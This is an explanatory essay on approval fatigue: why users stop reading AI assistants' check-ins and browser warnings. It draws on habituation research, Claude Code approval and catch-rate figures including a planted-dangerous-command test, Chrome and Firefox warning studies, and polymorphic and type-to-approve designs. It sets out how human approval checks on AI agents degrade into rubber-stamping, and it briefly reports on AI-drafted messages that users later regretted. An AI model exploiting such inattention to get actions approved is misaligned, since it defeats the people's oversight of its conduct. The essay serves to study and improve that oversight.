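# Approval fatigue: whether check-ins from AI assistants keep people deciding

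## What check-ins are for and why repeated prompts lose their effect

A check-in is a pause in which an AI assistant asks its user to review, decide or confirm something, so that the user stays involved in matters the assistant could settle alone. For example, an assistant that manages a household's money might pay the bills, move spare cash into savings, cancel unused subscriptions and renew the insurance. It asks "Shall I go ahead?" before each step, about six times a day. In the first week the account holder reads every question. By the third month she taps "yes" while doing something else, and one evening she approves an insurance renewal on terms she would have rejected if she had read them.

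Designers could make such check-ins opt-out, meaning on by default with a switch to turn them off. The standard objection is that people stop reading prompts they see often, so they would end up rubber-stamping, or approving requests without examining them. This decline in scrutiny as approvals pile up is called approval fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, applies the term to people who click "approve" so often that they no longer pay close attention to what they approve. The term does not specify what causes the decline. The cause matters because a new design may help with a prompt that has become too familiar, but it won't help with one that is nearly always pointless. Most of the evidence comes from older interruptions (browser security warnings, medication alerts in hospitals, cookie banners) and from the approval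 requests of AI agents, which are assistants that carry out actions as well as answer questions.

### Why keep a person deciding

A permission prompt asks someone to approve one specific action before the software carries it out. Its main purpose is to prevent harm, which other software can also do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews what the company's coding agent is about to do and sorts the actions into safe and risky. An update of 22 October 2026 announced that a similar arrangement would become the default in most Claude apps. A household assistant could use this sort of check to block a transfer to a fraudster without asking anybody. Check-ins are for questions that a classifier can't settle without taking the decision away from the people it belongs to, such as whether a family would rather overpay the mortgage or go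 to Portugal.

Someone who hands over her finances to an AI assistant may still want it to check in with her. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can write files, run commands and send messages from the user's own machine. The students rated the agent on five-point scales after each task. Trust dropped most sharply, to an average of 3.10, when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. The wish that the agent ask before acting was also strongest for that task, at 4.65. Checking which version of an assignment to submit carried higher stakes but drew no such reaction, apparently because the students could verify the result. They regretted that the agent had acted without showing them the action first, even when they rated the output a success. Pochampally and colleagues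 call this delegation regret.

A study of twenty students in 45-minute sessions cannot settle much, and each student encountered the email task only once. The score of 4.65 for "ask me first" therefore reflects what students wanted for the first email. Nobody knows whether the same students would still read the request before the two-hundredth.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a much larger set of conversations. The study used a privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find ones that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and later expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of conversations that users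 had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. So people can like a response in the moment and not endorse it later. Sharma and colleagues say a less worrying explanation is also possible, that people have a robust wish to defer. The study could not determine which explanation is right, because it analysed single conversations and could not check whether users who gave a thumbs-up later regretted it.

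Handing over a task isn't always a loss. According to Sharma and colleagues, someone who forgets how to steer by the stars but gains GPS has lost a skill without losing power over her life. They contrast this with a person who cares about a forest but has no time, so she lets an AI write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect her position, she has acted against her values even though she saw the facts and judged them by those values. In the household, comparing electricity tariffs is like steering by the stars, while deciding whether to lend a brother money is more like commenting on the forest. A person can ask to hand over both and, on reflection, want to make the loan decision herself.

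### Four causes of unread prompts

When the account holder stops reading, at least four different things may have happened.

Habituation is the weakening of a response as a stimulus is repeated. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from 1970. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. The brain then automatically compares later warnings with the model, and a match suppresses the response without the person deciding to ignore anything. A day without warnings weakens the model, so attention should partly recover. Attention should also return when a warning looks different, because it doesn't match the model. Brain scans and eye tracking supported both predictions.

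Psychologists have long agreed on a list of nine or ten regularities of habituation, which Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, quote from a 2009 review. Several bear on prompts:

- More frequent repetition brings a faster or deeper decline.
- The response recovers after a pause, but after several rounds of decline and recovery it falls more quickly.
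- The decline spreads to similar stimuli, and less to dissimilar ones.
- An unrelated interruption can revive the response to the old stimulus, though this trick also wears off with use.

If the same pattern holds when people read prompts, a harmless daily "Shall I go ahead?" makes them less attentive to the rare important question that looks just like it, and possibly to their bank's fraud alerts.

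Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues defend a model that gives a mechanism for this. It treats the mental representation of a stimulus as a large set of elements, each of them inactive, active or refractory (temporarily unable to respond). In their standard example, a stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. In each time step, 10% of active elements become refractory, and only 2% of refractory ones recover. When the stimulus is repeated after 32 steps, many elements are still refractory, and the response peaks at about half its first height. The decline lasts from one day to the next because the surroundings become associated with the stimulus and put its elements into the refractory state in advance. On this account, the breakfast table is part of why the breakfast prompt goes unnoticed. The figures come from simulations that match no particular experiment, and much of the evidence for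 the regularities concerns reflexes such as startle in rats, which are very different from reading a sentence about insurance.

Habit concerns actions rather than attention. Vance and colleagues define it as a learned response that a cue sets off automatically and that people acquire because it has served them well, whereas habituation needs neither an action nor a reward. Tapping "yes" is rewarding every time because it clears the screen. The account holder may see the prompt and find that she has already tapped it. Such a habit should persist after a fortnight's holiday, and after a change of colour scheme if the cue (the buzz of the phone, the time of day, the button at the bottom right) stays the same. It should falter when the required movement changes. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón reported in 2007 that people in a laboratory ignored a security warning less often in risky situations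 when its buttons changed places at random. They credited reduced habituation, but habit would explain the result at least as well.

Overload depends on how much is arriving now, regardless of what the person has seen before. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, a paper on why people ignore security advice, the Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) describes an "effort budget" for security. Once the budget runs out, a person can take up a new piece of advice only by dropping an old one. Herley infers this budget from the volume of advice, such as a US government list of the time with 51 tips that each led to at least a full page of text. He doesn't measure the budget, so overload has weaker support here than habituation does. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If overload is the cause, a person would skim forty prompts on her first day with the assistant,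 but after three years of use she would still read the only prompt of a quiet day.

Prompts can also lose their effect through reasonable discounting. Someone who knows that nearly all the prompts she gets are false alarms, meaning they appear when nothing is wrong, may skip them on purpose, and she may be right to. Herley makes this case for certificate errors, the warnings a browser shows when it can't verify a website's identity. As far as he could determine, every certificate error that users saw was a false alarm.

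The four causes lead to different expectations when something about the prompts changes:

| Cause | After a two-week break | With a new look | With far fewer prompts today | When more prompts turn out to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention partly recovers, then falls faster | Attention returns for a while | Slower decline, but past exposure still counts | No direct effect |
| Habit | The tap survives | The tap survives if cue and button stay put | The tap survives | The tap survives until it costs the person something |
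| Overload | No change if the load is the same | No change | Reading returns at once | Little change while the load lasts |
| Discounting | No change | No change, unless the look carries information | No change if the share of false alarms is the same | Reading returns as the person notices |

In practice, the causes overlap. A person who sensibly dismisses three hundred false alarms also practises the same tap three hundred times, and may keep doing it after the reason for it is gone. Researchers have also been quick to attribute ignored warnings to habituation without testing for it. Vance and colleagues list eleven earlier studies of habituation to security warnings. None of them followed people over time, and seven only inferred habituation from some other result. Krol and colleagues (2012), for instance, found that 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and that 56% of those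 later blamed their daily exposure to warnings, an answer that fits all four causes. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011) found that people disregarded several different browser warnings about equally and attributed this to habituation, but users who thought every version was a false alarm would have behaved the same way.

### When reading a prompt pays

Discounting has the advantage that one can write it down. Reading a prompt pays if

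p × r × L > t

where p is the chance that something is wrong, r the chance that reading reveals it, L the loss that the person then avoids, and t the time that reading takes, with L and t in the same unit. Suppose that one in 500 of the household assistant's questions hides a mistake, that careful reading exposes half of the mistakes, and that each one costs two hours of phone calls to undo. Then p × r × L is 1/500 × 0.5 × 7,200 seconds, or 7.2 seconds. A prompt that takes 20 seconds to read is not worth reading. At six prompts a day the account holder would meet one mistake in about twelve weeks. Over those weeks careful reading would cost her some two and three quarter hours and save her, on average, one. For the 20 seconds to pay, mistakes would have to turn up in more than one prompt in 180, or cost more than about five and a half hours each.

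The rule takes a comparison that Herley makes for a whole population and applies it to a single prompt. In his example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. That averages six minutes per user a year, or just under one second a day. Any daily precaution that takes longer wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. The rule also shows why a fuller explanation in a prompt can backfire, since the extra text may raise r but also raises t.

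The rule's weak point is that the account holder doesn't know p. She has to guess it from experience, which is a poor guide to rare events. If one prompt in 100 hid a mistake, reading each prompt would save her 36 seconds on average, clearly more than the reading takes, yet 100 prompts in a row would still contain no mistakes more than a third of the time. Once she stops reading, she also misses the mistakes that would have corrected her guess, unless she learns of them some other way.

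L includes only the losses that the person counts. Herley notes that banks absorbed almost all the money that online fraudsters took, so users had good reason not to count it. But a husband with savings in the same account might object if the user didn't count his losses.

The loss of competence is easy to overlook. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of AI systems wears down the knowledge and critical judgement that oversight requires. The account holder loses an ability that she may value for its own sake or need on the day the assistant fails, and no single skipped prompt weakens it enough for her to notice. The decline also lowers r in the rule. After five years without looking at an insurance policy, she is less likely to spot a bad one, so reading becomes even less worthwhile and she reads even less. This is a position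 paper, and the evidence it gathers comes from other activities, including essay writing and programming. Nobody knows how fast the decline would be for someone who approves household payments.

The worked example's most important omission is that it counts an action as "wrong" only if it contains a mistake. When an assistant checks in about the loan to the brother, it may have made no mistake, but it still needs to know what she wants. Otherwise she could end up with an outcome she would not have chosen. If such cases count as wrong, p might be one in five instead of one in 500. With r close to 1, 20 seconds of reading would then be worthwhile even for a choice worth only two minutes of her time. Figures from Anthropic are at least compatible with this. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to carry out a single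 action. Plans are presumably where people's wishes and the agent's intentions differ most.

### Approval rates and catch rates

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that users don't read permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would also approve. Suppose that 30 commands in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random without reading also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one dangerous command. The same problem affects the click-through rate (the share of warnings that people dismiss in order to continue) and the override rate (the share of medication alerts that clinicians dismiss while keeping their order). Either rate can be high because people are careless or because careful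 people are shown bad warnings.

The two reviewers differ in their catch rate, the share of bad requests that a reviewer refuses. It is 100% for the perfect reviewer and about 3% for the random one. To calculate it, someone has to know which requests were bad, independently of what the reviewer decided. Ordinary usage records seldom contain that information, because a bad request that was approved looks like any other approval.

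Researchers can test scrutiny more directly by planting bad requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. Unlike the 97% figure, this is evidence of poor scrutiny, but it has weaknesses. The testers were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so they had little reason to read the prompts. Anthropic also published the result in support of its own automated alternative. Any catch rate should be reported with the share of harmless requests that people refuse, because a person who refused every request would also catch every dangerous one.

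Mitchell and colleagues propose routinely planting errors to check whether overseers are still paying attention. They also suggest watching for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays constant. Review times are easier to collect, since no errors need to be planted, but harder to interpret, because people also speed up as they learn where to look.

Planting works best when everyone would agree on the right answer. For example, a tester could slip a forged invoice into the household's payments and see whether the account holder stops it. But only she can say whether her "yes" to the loan to the brother was a mistake. To score that check-in, a tester would need her answer from before the prompt appeared or well after it.

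## Browser security warnings: why click-through rates differ so widely

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it checks the site's certificate, a digital document in which an organisation the browser trusts vouches for the site's identity. If the check fails, the browser stops loading the page and shows a certificate warning, which users can usually dismiss. The check can fail because an attacker has intercepted the connection, say on an airport's Wi-Fi, but also because the site's owner forgot to renew the certificate or a hotel network sent the user to its login page. The browser usually can't determine which of these happened, so it leaves the user to decide whether to continue.

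Nobody knows how often a certificate warning signals a real attack, but Weinberger and Felt believe that false alarms are much more common (*A Week to Remember*, 2016). *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites earlier work in which 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered false warnings because their owners had set them up wrongly. Warnings about malware (malicious software) and phishing (sites that trick people into giving away passwords) are more reliable, because Chrome and Firefox show them for sites on a list that Google maintains, and the list is almost never wrong. In the reading rule, p is tiny for a certificate warning and close to 1 for a malware warning.

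### The 2013 field study

Akhawe and Felt counted what users did after 25.4 million of these warnings, most of them in May and June 2013. The data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics with the makers of their browser. The click-through rates were:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

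For every type of warning except Chrome's certificate warning, users turned back most of the time. Laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates. In one, between 55% and 100% of participants clicked through certificate warnings, depending on the browser and the site. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated that study, more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

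In both browsers, users dismissed certificate warnings at least three times as often as the other two types, which makes sense if they had learned which warnings tend to be false alarms. But false alarms alone don't explain why Chrome users dismissed certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, since both groups encountered the same faulty certificates. The Firefox figure comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people using pre-release versions. Pre-release use doesn't explain the gap either, because users of Chrome's beta version clicked through even more often than other Chrome users, at 73.3%.

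### Why Chrome users clicked through twice as often

Firefox users had to click three times to get past a certificate warning, and Chrome users only once. Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks had much effect on click-through rates. Chrome required one more click than Firefox for malware and phishing warnings, yet its users still clicked through them more often. About 85% of the Firefox users who reached the third click on a certificate warning went ahead with it.

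The warnings also looked different. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which a random group of Chrome users saw a copy of the Firefox warning for ten days. The click-through rate was 56.1%, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation window, which might have lowered the rate by another eight percentage points. Design therefore explained 12 to 20 of the 37 points between the browsers. The copy was just as effective without the picture of the policeman, so the picture did not contribute to the difference.

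Novelty doesn't seem to explain this result, though an unfamiliar warning may attract attention because it is new. Polymorphic warnings change their appearance each time for this reason. The rate stayed steady for all ten days, and people who repeatedly saw the copy dismissed it no more often. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that ten days may have been too short for the novelty to wear off.

Part of the gap comes from warnings that the rates leave out. Chrome had a built-in list of important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, on which users could not dismiss a certificate warning. Warnings that users could not dismiss made up 20% of Chrome's total but only 1% of Firefox's, and Akhawe and Felt excluded them because they offered no choice. Firefox users could dismiss the warnings on most of the sites on Chrome's list, and if they usually turned back instead, that lowered Firefox's rate. Akhawe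 and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the gap, on the generous assumption that Chrome users would never have clicked through on those sites.

The browsers also differed in whether they stored a user's decision to proceed to a site. Firefox by default stored it permanently and didn't warn her about the same certificate again. Chrome, as Akhawe and Felt describe it, showed the warning on every visit. They imagine a user who leaves one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. The same behavior gives her a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox, where she sees two warnings and dismisses one, and 90% in Chrome, where she sees ten and dismisses nine.

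Weinberger and Felt describe Chrome's rule a little differently: Chrome remembered a decision until the browser restarted, on average slightly less than a day later. By their account, the example works for nine visits on nine different days, but not for nine visits in one afternoon.

A high click-through rate may only mean that the software keeps repeating a question the user has already answered. The approval rates of AI agents are ambiguous in the same way if an agent asks again about a command its user has allowed before.

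### Signs of fatigue in the timing

Akhawe and Felt did find a pattern that they interpret as fatigue. Chrome's warning named the specific error, and they compared the three most common ones:

| Error | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings | Click-through rate | Time within which users clicked through about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
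| Certificate expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People dismissed warnings about common errors more often and faster than warnings about rarer ones. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would people repeatedly visiting the same site. Suppose someone's office server uses a certificate the office issued itself. Every morning she sees the warning about an untrusted issuer and correctly dismisses it within a second. Her visits make this error more common, raise its click-through rate and shorten the typical response time, even if she would read any unfamiliar warning carefully. An expired certificate is more likely to surprise her because the site worked normally before, an explanation that Akhawe and Felt also offer.

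Firefox, which didn't repeat warnings about sites a user had accepted, showed a much smaller difference. Users who reached its final window confirmed 87.1% of exceptions for untrusted issuers and 80.7% for expired certificates, a gap of six points instead of 24. This fits the repeat-visit explanation but supports it only weakly, because these users had already clicked twice to proceed, and Akhawe and Felt think the window simply explained the errors badly.

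The timing shows that many people didn't read the text. Of those who clicked through in Chrome, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while it took 3.5 seconds for 47% of those who turned back to do so. But somebody who recognises a warning may not need to read it. In 21.3% of cases, people who saw Firefox's final window unticked the box that would have stored their decision permanently, which suggests deliberate choice.

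### What Google changed

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues designed and tested a new certificate warning for Chrome, which Google released in August 2014 (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). It replaced the technical text with a short, plain explanation under the title "Your connection is not private". The button for leaving became bright blue, and users now had to click "Advanced" to find the link for proceeding. Adherence, the share of warnings after which users don't proceed, rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

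Nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. In a controlled test before the release, adherence was 30.9% with the old warning, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with both the new text and the new layout.

The new warning barely improved users' understanding. In a survey question with two possible answers, 49.2% of people who saw the new text correctly said that someone who ignored it might have their email read by a hacker, up from 37.7% with the old text but no better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% correctly picked bank statements as the information at risk, while 65% chose "all of the above". The new design steered people towards the safer action without making them better at judging when a warning mattered. Such steering is useful only when the software can determine which answer is safer, which it can't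 do for questions such as the loan to the brother.

Adherence also overstates how many people stay safe, since someone who turns back can open the same site in another browser. Google had no way to count such cases. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes a later redesign of the Firefox warning. It reports that 4.7% to 8.5% of people shown the new warning said they would try another browser, compared with 10% to 11.3% of people shown a Chrome warning.

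The stable adherence rate is encouraging, but most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to become habituated. The result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a household assistant that asks six questions a day.

Google also tested how long Chrome should remember a decision to proceed. Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned each user to one of six rules, waited three months so that stored decisions could begin to expire, then recorded responses to 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. They also measured "regret", or how often people who had dismissed a warning turned back when it reappeared.

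| How long Chrome remembered a decision | Adherence | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Weinberger and Felt would accept up to five points of extra regret, so they chose one week. Chrome adopted the rule in September 2015. The experiment is also evidence that memory is one cause of the gap between the browsers, because changing this rule alone could move Chrome's adherence from below Firefox's 67% to above it.

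The one-week rule could have raised adherence without changing people's behaviour, including how carefully they read the warnings. Out of 100 warnings under the old rule, users heeded about 56 and dismissed 44. Suppose that the one-week rule merely removed 20 of those dismissals, because the users had recently accepted the same sites. They would then heed 56 of the remaining 80 warnings, or 70%, almost exactly the figure in the experiment. Weinberger and Felt hope that rarer warnings will become more credible over time, but a rise in adherence can't show that this has happened.

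Weinberger and Felt measured regret by whether people who saw the warning again decided differently. One in five did after a week, and one in four after a month. They concede that the measure is imperfect, since some people may have turned back because they were distracted. Still, a browser can keep acting on a stored "yes" after the user has stopped agreeing with it, and an assistant that keeps standing approvals would run the same risk. When they asked people how long Chrome should remember such a decision, 58% of Australians and 51% of Americans chose "once, while I'm using the website". So about half said they wanted to decide each time, although most people in the experiment gave the same answer again.

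Remembering a decision only suppresses repeated false alarms, but engineers can also remove their cause. Akhawe and Felt pointed to systems that verify a certificate by comparing what several computers around the network receive, instead of relying on a trusted issuer. These systems would eliminate warnings about untrusted issuers, which made up between 38% and 56% of the total, but not warnings about mismatched names.

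New security rules need not produce many warnings, either. According to an abstract in the CPS-VO research archive, Certificate Transparency, a system for logging certificates publicly, came into wide use with minimal breakage and few warnings. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will no longer trust certificates from issuers that use a particular type of key. Google has contacted all the affected issuers and is urging site owners to replace their certificates before that date, which would spare visitors a warning they could do nothing about.

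### What users say about their reasons

In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had heeded or ignored real warnings as they encountered them. Users gave many reasons, which varied with the context. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that kept people from deciding well, and concluded that further progress depends on clearing up a range of smaller misunderstandings.

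This counts against the idea that repetition explains most ignored warnings, but asking people is a poor way to detect habituation. If Vance and colleagues are right that habituation suppresses attention without any conscious decision, habituated users won't know it happened and may give some other plausible reason for ignoring the warning. Habituation may also have been a bigger problem in 2013, because by 2018 Chrome had been remembering users' decisions for more than two years.

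Click-through rates differ partly because people trust some websites more than others, which is a separate cause from repetition. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) analysed 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. Users ignored 25.4% of them when they had visited the site before and 13.1% when they hadn't. In a separate survey, people said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realise that attackers can compromise reputable sites too.

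In February 2013 attackers compromised an advertising network, and malware warnings appeared on YouTube and ABC News. A few news outlets covered the incident and advised readers to heed the warnings. The click-through rate fell from 15% to 8% that day, although many people were seeing warnings on sites they knew and trusted. It returned to 15% once the warnings on those sites stopped. Almuhimedi and colleagues can't be sure what caused the drop, but it looks as though people took the warnings seriously because they had independent reason to believe them. If so, people can start paying attention to even a very familiar warning again within a day.

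### Chrome's new warning for unencrypted sites

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without encryption. Until then, Chrome had marked such sites "Not Secure" in the address bar, a label that is easy to overlook and appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data. The prompt became the default for all users in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026). Users can switch it off in the settings.

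Google made Chrome warn users by default before loading unencrypted (HTTP) sites when few sites would still trigger the warning. By late 2025, encrypted connections made up 97% to 99% of visits to public sites on most platforms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Chrome To Warn Users Before Loading HTTP Sites Starting Next Year*. Chrome also doesn't warn about addresses that can't obtain a publicly trusted certificate, such as the settings page of a home router. Once a user has allowed a site, Chrome doesn't ask again unless the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. As a result, nearly 95% of desktop users see no warnings in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more.

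Under the two-week rule, someone who visits an unencrypted site every few days is never asked about it again. The one-week rule for certificates made even regular visitors decide again, because each decision expired after a week.

Chrome also varies some warnings by how likely a site is to be harmful. In Enhanced Protection mode, it shows a small pop-up for sites that merely look suspicious and keeps the full red page for sites that are very probably harmful, according to Finance.ua's *Chrome попереджатиме про підозрілі сайти ще до їх відкриття* (2026). So people who see the red page still have good reason to believe it.

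Google's figures for the new prompt about unencrypted sites show how often people see it, but not how often they click through it. In *HTTPS-Only Modes*, Davitt and Murdoch (2025) found little or no research on how people react to this type of warning.

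## Warnings built to hold attention: changing looks and forced responses

Google dealt with repeated certificate warnings mainly by showing fewer of them. An assistant has less room to do that, because its user wants to be consulted. Designers can still try to keep a prompt noticeable when the user sees it six times a day. A polymorphic design changes how the prompt looks each time. Other designs block the approve button until the user has done something with the important text, such as typing it out.

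### Brain activity and eye movements over five days

Most research on polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, comes from one group centred on Brigham Young University in Utah. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 25 people for *From Warning to Wallpaper* and found that regions related to attention habituated less to polymorphic warnings than to fixed ones. The mouse movements of 80 people at their own computers also indicated less habituation to polymorphic warnings. The four variations that held attention best, of the twelve the group tried, were an added warning symbol, a red background, a jiggling animation and a zoom.

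These tests took place in single sessions, so the novelty might have worn off within days. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned each of 15 people, aged 19 to 29, at the same time of day on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the warnings were. Twenty warnings appeared four times each in a fixed form, and 20 others appeared once in each of the four varying forms. The other 100 images were ordinary software screens. Twenty of those were new each day, which allowed the researchers to tell habituation from tiredness.

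Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as a warning was repeated. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, found that it had already dropped sharply by the second showing. Participants' eyes also stopped at fewer points on the screen, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

Participants recovered only partly overnight. Within a day, they made about 0.25 fewer of these stops with each repetition, or about 0.76 fewer at the fourth showing than at the first. By the next morning they had regained 0.37, roughly half of that loss, so most days started a little lower than the one before. In the scans, recovery was clear up to the fourth day but not on the fifth.

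Changing the warnings' look slowed the decline within a day by about a third, from 0.31 stops per repetition to 0.20, and the decline over the whole week by about a fifth. It didn't improve overnight recovery, although Vance and colleagues had predicted it would.

The experiment can't show that any of this affects decisions. The text of a warning never changed during the week, so a participant who had read it on Monday lost nothing by only glancing at it on Thursday. The household's account holder is at risk only if she also just glances at the prompt that contains something new.

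### Three weeks of app permissions on phones

The group's second experiment tested this. Students installed and ranked three apps every weekday for three weeks, using their own Android phones and an app store that the researchers had built. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. Most were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. Four were risky: charging purchases to the student's credit card, deleting photos, recording through the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The researchers told students not to install apps with any of these four permissions, and students had to pass a short quiz on them before starting. Students believed that the store had nothing to do with the university and that they might lose their course credit if they installed too many risky apps.

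Of 134 students, 102 took part long enough to be counted. The warning always looked the same for 55 of them. For the other 47, it changed at random among four forms, which the researchers replaced with four new ones every four days. Students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, and 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission. The share of risky apps that students refused is a catch rate, because they all knew which apps they should refuse.

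Both groups began at 87%. After three weeks the catch rate was 55% with the fixed warning and 76% with the changing one. Vance and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which each warning a student had seen lowered the odds of refusing the next risky app, by about 2.7% with the fixed warning and 1.2% with the changing one. At 4.7 warnings a day, their coefficients imply the weekly values in this table:

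| | Fixed warning | Changing warning |
|---|---|---|
| Start, measured | 87% | 87% |
| After one week, calculated | 81% | 88% |
| After two weeks, calculated | 69% | 85% |
| After three weeks, calculated | 54% | 81% |
| End, measured | 55% | 76% |

The calculated values are rough, especially for the changing warning, where the model ends up five points too high. The model also assumes a smooth decline, so it can't show whether students gave up suddenly.

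The catch rate fell by 32 points with the fixed warning and by 11 with the changing one, so about two thirds of the decline depended on the warning looking the same every time. This is one of the few direct estimates of how much repetition contributes to approval fatigue, though it comes from about a hundred students. The estimate may also include some effect of habit, since half of the changing warning's sixteen forms were animated and an animation can disrupt a practised tap.

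Discounting is a rival explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they could have concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups. That is a good answer for the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, but the 11-point drop seen even with the changing warning could be due to discounting, boredom or habituation that the new looks failed to prevent.

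A catch rate of 76% is probably too optimistic for a household assistant. More than a third of the students' warnings listed something risky, whereas perhaps one household prompt in 500 contains a mistake. The students were also looking for four phrases they had learned in advance, rather than working out whether an insurance policy was worth renewing.

Designers could also run out of new looks. Over three weeks, a student saw each of the sixteen forms only four or five times. At six prompts a day, the account holder would see each form about 137 times in the first year. Nobody has tested whether people get used to the changes themselves when they see each form that often. If they do, designers would need a steady stream of new forms, which would make the prompt harder to recognise as the assistant's.

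### Making people swipe over or type the key text

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested designs that delay the risky choice until users have had a chance to notice the important part of a message. In the swipe design, users must move the mouse over that text from left to right before the approve button works. In the type design, they must copy the text into a box without pasting. A third design highlights the text and makes them wait five seconds. Users can refuse at any time without doing any of this.

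The first test used people who hadn't seen the designs before. Online workers who thought they were reviewing games came to a page that asked them to install Microsoft's Silverlight software, and 2,277 of them reached the installation window. The window gave the publisher's name correctly for some workers and as "Miicr0s0ft" for others. Afterwards, the workers chose the publisher's name from a list that included both spellings.

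| Design | Installed, correct name | Installed, false name | Installed, false name, and couldn't identify it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary window | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Swipe | 56% | 36% | 26% |
| Highlight and wait | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| Type | 60% | 32% | 8% |

People who saw the ordinary window installed the software just as often under the false name as under the correct one. Requiring people to type halved installations under the false name and barely affected those under the correct name, so it didn't just make people refuse everything. The result for swiping on its own wasn't statistically significant.

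The last column is less encouraging than it looks, because most of the people who installed the software after typing the false name remembered that name. Of 96 people who had to type it, 31 installed the software, and 23 of those (24% of the 96) later picked the misspelled name from the list. With the ordinary window, only about 10% installed the software and could identify the false name. Typing turned many uninformed approvals into refusals, but it turned others into approvals by people who had seen the problem and either didn't recognise it as one or didn't mind. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said that their antivirus software would protect them. Cognitive forcing designs, which require some reasoning before approval, aim to reduce approvals of this kind.

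To test repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues used a more artificial task, which 872 people completed. Participants dismissed as many identical windows as they could in five minutes. A line in each window showed how many they had dismissed, and "yes" was the only button that worked. Halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early. Only 14% of people with the ordinary window followed it the first time it appeared. The rate was 15% when the line was yellow on black, a style that follows the American standard for physical warning signs. This style had worked well on people seeing it for the first time. With the swipe design, 58% followed the instruction immediately, and with the type design 73% did, after roughly 22 repetitions.

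A year later Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, varied the number of repetitions. Without any special design, the share of people who noticed the change fell to about a third as repetition increased. It didn't fall when people had to swipe or type, so the researchers described both designs as resilient to habituation. Designs that only delayed people also helped, but some lost their effect with more repetition. Swiping and typing seem to have worked because they made people interact with the very words that might change.

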